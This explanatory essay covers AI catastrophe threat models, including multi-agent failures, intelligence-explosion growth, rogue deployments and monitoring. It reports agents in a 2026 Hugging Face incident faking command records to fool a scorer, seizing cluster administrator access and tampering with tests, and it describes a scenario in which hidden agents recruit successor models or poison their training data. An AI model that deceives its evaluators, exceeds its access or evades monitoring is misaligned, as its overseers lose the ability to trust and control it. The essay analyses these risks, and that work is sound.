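The credit-limit example proves by arithmetic that safe agents can form an unsafe group, so no experiment could refute that claim. The claim that such groups could cause a catastrophe is easier to test. It would lose support if serious incidents per agent became rarer as companies connected many more agents, or if agents from different developers, tested together, got better at settling conflicts and refusing to collude.

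The accumulative version is harder to test, since it covers decades and allows for temporary recoveries. Recovery time may be the best thing to measure. Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If power grids and markets kept recovering from AI failures as quickly as before, that would be evidence against a slow slide towards collapse.

The clearest evidence against the self-improvement model would be a company where AI did nearly all the research and computing power grew at its usual rate, but progress was no faster than before. A slow year caused by a chip shortage would be much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't currently check this. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of the returns to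 research. Even clear evidence against an intelligence explosion wouldn't show that people can control very capable AI, because steady progress might still produce it later.

### One mind or a society of minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single enormous mind that keeps improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They predict that any intelligence explosion will be social, with billions of people interacting with even more AI agents.

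One of their arguments is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to know what the accounts did for the whole economy.

Their other argument comes from experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several points of view, without being trained to. In the experiments, strengthening this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems.

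Neither argument rules out a single dominant system. Our ancestors couldn't enlarge their brains at will, so forming groups was one of the few ways to become more capable. AI developers can build larger models as well as larger groups of models. A model that reasons by simulating a debate is still a single model that one company trains and can switch off.

The bigger problem is that the growth model doesn't depend on a single mind. Its input is research effort, which a million cooperating agents can supply as well as one large system. Chan and colleagues even cite Evans and colleagues, alongside I. J. Good and Alan Turing, for the idea that AI will design better AI. The argument may therefore refute a popular picture of the singularity, but it doesn't refute the growth model.

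The number of minds matters more for control. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to check one another, as courts and legislatures do. Each agent would fill a fixed role, much like a judge or an attorney, and governments would have their own AI systems to audit those of companies. This would work best if the agents were really different from one another. In the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and his guest, Ajeya Cotra, worry that nearly all AI research may come to run on the models of two companies, a workforce Cotra describes as "millions of copies of two dudes." Even if those agents were organized as a society, they could still have many of the weaknesses of a single mind.

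Evans and colleagues also warn that believing in a single-mind singularity leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. The criticism is fair for policies aimed only at a single system. But a rule requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would be just as useful if the AI were a society of agents.

### When the AI researchers are a network

Staff at leading AI companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, according to Chan and colleagues. The workforce in an intelligence explosion would therefore be a multi-agent system and could fail in the same ways as other multi-agent systems.

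Some of these failures would slow the explosion down. The simple growth model assumes that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research. If the extra agents duplicated one another's work more than human researchers do, useful research might rise only by a factor of 2^λ, with λ below 1. The growth rate would then be

g = c·A^(λa−b),

and it would rise only if λ were greater than b/a. In the earlier example with a = 1.2 and b = 1, λ would have to exceed 0.83, so each doubling would have to bring at least 78% more useful research. That isn't guaranteed, since more than half the agents in one of Anthropic's swarms independently picked one of the same two projects. If agents learned to coordinate better than people do, λ could also be above 1. Fixing coordination failures would make many networks safer, but it could also make an explosion more likely.

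Other failures could corrupt the research itself. Cotra's scenario starts with a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on a company's computers that no person launched or knows about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had fixed budgets and, in the period she studied, apparently no way to launch more agents. She imagines a slightly more capable group that could launch 100 to 10,000 more agents with the monitoring switched off.

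The company would keep training new models. The hidden group could contact each one and recruit it, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal. In Cotra's words, the group could "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion." People might miss the signs because ordinary agents make so many odd mistakes. If an AI investigator overlooked something important, its users would probably assume it had been sloppy.

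There is a small precedent. On 19 July, OpenAI agents running on a different model found the message board that the earlier agents had used. Building on that work, they replaced the programs in their test with altered versions that were easier to break into, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. The earlier agents had in effect passed unfinished work to a different model, but only through notes that the later agents happened to find. They hadn't influenced how anyone trained the later model, which is the crucial step in Cotra's scenario.

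The scenario needs a series of new models, but progress doesn't have to accelerate. Patel thinks self-improvement may not take off until the 2030s, and Cotra is also very uncertain about the timing. She accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but doubts that this would guarantee that they did.

### Was the Hugging Face attack half-way to a takeover?

Soon after the investigators published their report, Cotra wrote that the incident felt to her like "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as struck by the incident's scale and by the agents' cooperation, ambitious goals and deceptiveness. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating had involved one agent that changed a test or looked up an answer. She thought another jump of that size could motivate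 agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment, and that leading agents would probably be able to do so within six months. Her six-month forecast was about this first step and did not extend to a takeover.

Some details support her concern. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were meant to fool the scoring program, but the human investigators relied on the same records. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having established a hidden presence there, though he doubted that they had.

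Critics first question the evidence about models' motives. The computer scientist Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models have also learned from many stories about rebellious AI, and may imitate them when describing themselves. Newport blames companies for letting agents run for long periods without supervision, and wants strict legal liability for the damage.

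Newport's objection is a good reason to distrust dramatic quotations from the agents. It is a weaker reason to doubt the record of their actions, since they did break into Hugging Face. One reader replied that talking about an agent's beliefs can lead to testable predictions. For example, if the agents hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check their methods, they probably wouldn't have tried so hard to deceive it.

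Venkatesh Rao takes a middle position in an essay written with AI assistance. He thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent goal. He suggests editing an agent's written reasoning during a task to see whether its actions change. If they don't, investigators can learn little from the reasoning about what caused the actions. He also reports the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's objection that an attacker's ability can only be judged relative to the target's defences. OpenAI had isolated its agents poorly, so the same agents might have achieved much less elsewhere. The objection doesn't entirely answer Cotra, because her scenario starts inside an AI company, and OpenAI's defences were the ones that failed.

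The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that got out of control and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team within weeks, but building a wider international network took until about 2005. The article calls both events normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems will produce however well people run them. It recommends building similar institutions for AI agents and warns against banning whole categories of experiments. The comparison is helpful for planning a response, but the worm couldn't change its approach when something failed, and it couldn't influence the design of later worms.

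It is also unclear what "half-way" measures. After July, the agents would still have had to complete at least four difficult steps: hide from people for a long time, launch agents of their own, influence the training of new models, and turn control of one company into much wider power. For the last step, Cotra expects governments and armed forces to depend on the company's AI. If each step had an even chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. Someone could therefore agree that half the steps had happened and still think a takeover unlikely. The even odds are only an illustration, and agents that managed the first two steps might find the others easier.

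### Different priorities, and some shared ones

For people worried mainly about self-improvement, the place to look is inside the leading companies, which use their best models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test these models before internal use, and that auditors could work inside the companies, much as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They also want governments to prepare ways to slow automated research, such as a limit on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except its favourite.

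In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. OpenAI has since slowed its most advanced development while it strengthens its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

A slowdown would give researchers more time to study groups of agents, but it wouldn't have prevented the flour order, because agents that could make that mistake already exist. For networks, the priority is managing the connections between agents, for example by testing different companies' agents together, tracing each agent to a responsible owner, and capping the group's total spending.

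The two sets of priorities can conflict over how many developers there should be. Patel argues that independent models, including open ones that anyone can download, might be more likely to report a conspiracy among other agents. A wider range of models might also reduce correlated failures, at least a little. But more companies at the frontier would mean more competition and more laboratories to inspect. Cotra thinks open models will be too far behind to keep the leading ones in check, though she values them for safety research.

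Isolation helps against both kinds of threat. Chan and colleagues propose running some tests on networks with no internet connection. This would have protected Hugging Face, and would make it harder for a self-improving system to copy itself to outside computers. Companies also have reason to report incidents under both families of threat model, since a message board between agents could be an early sign of either a harmful swarm or a rogue deployment.

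Monitoring agents' reasoning could serve both purposes too. OpenAI's monitors could have given early warning of the July attack, but they weren't running during the test, as MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes. Similar monitors might catch an agent planning to tamper with its successor's training data. Monitoring would work only as long as agents wrote down what they really planned to do, so Newport's doubts about written reasoning apply to it as well as to Cotra's evidence.
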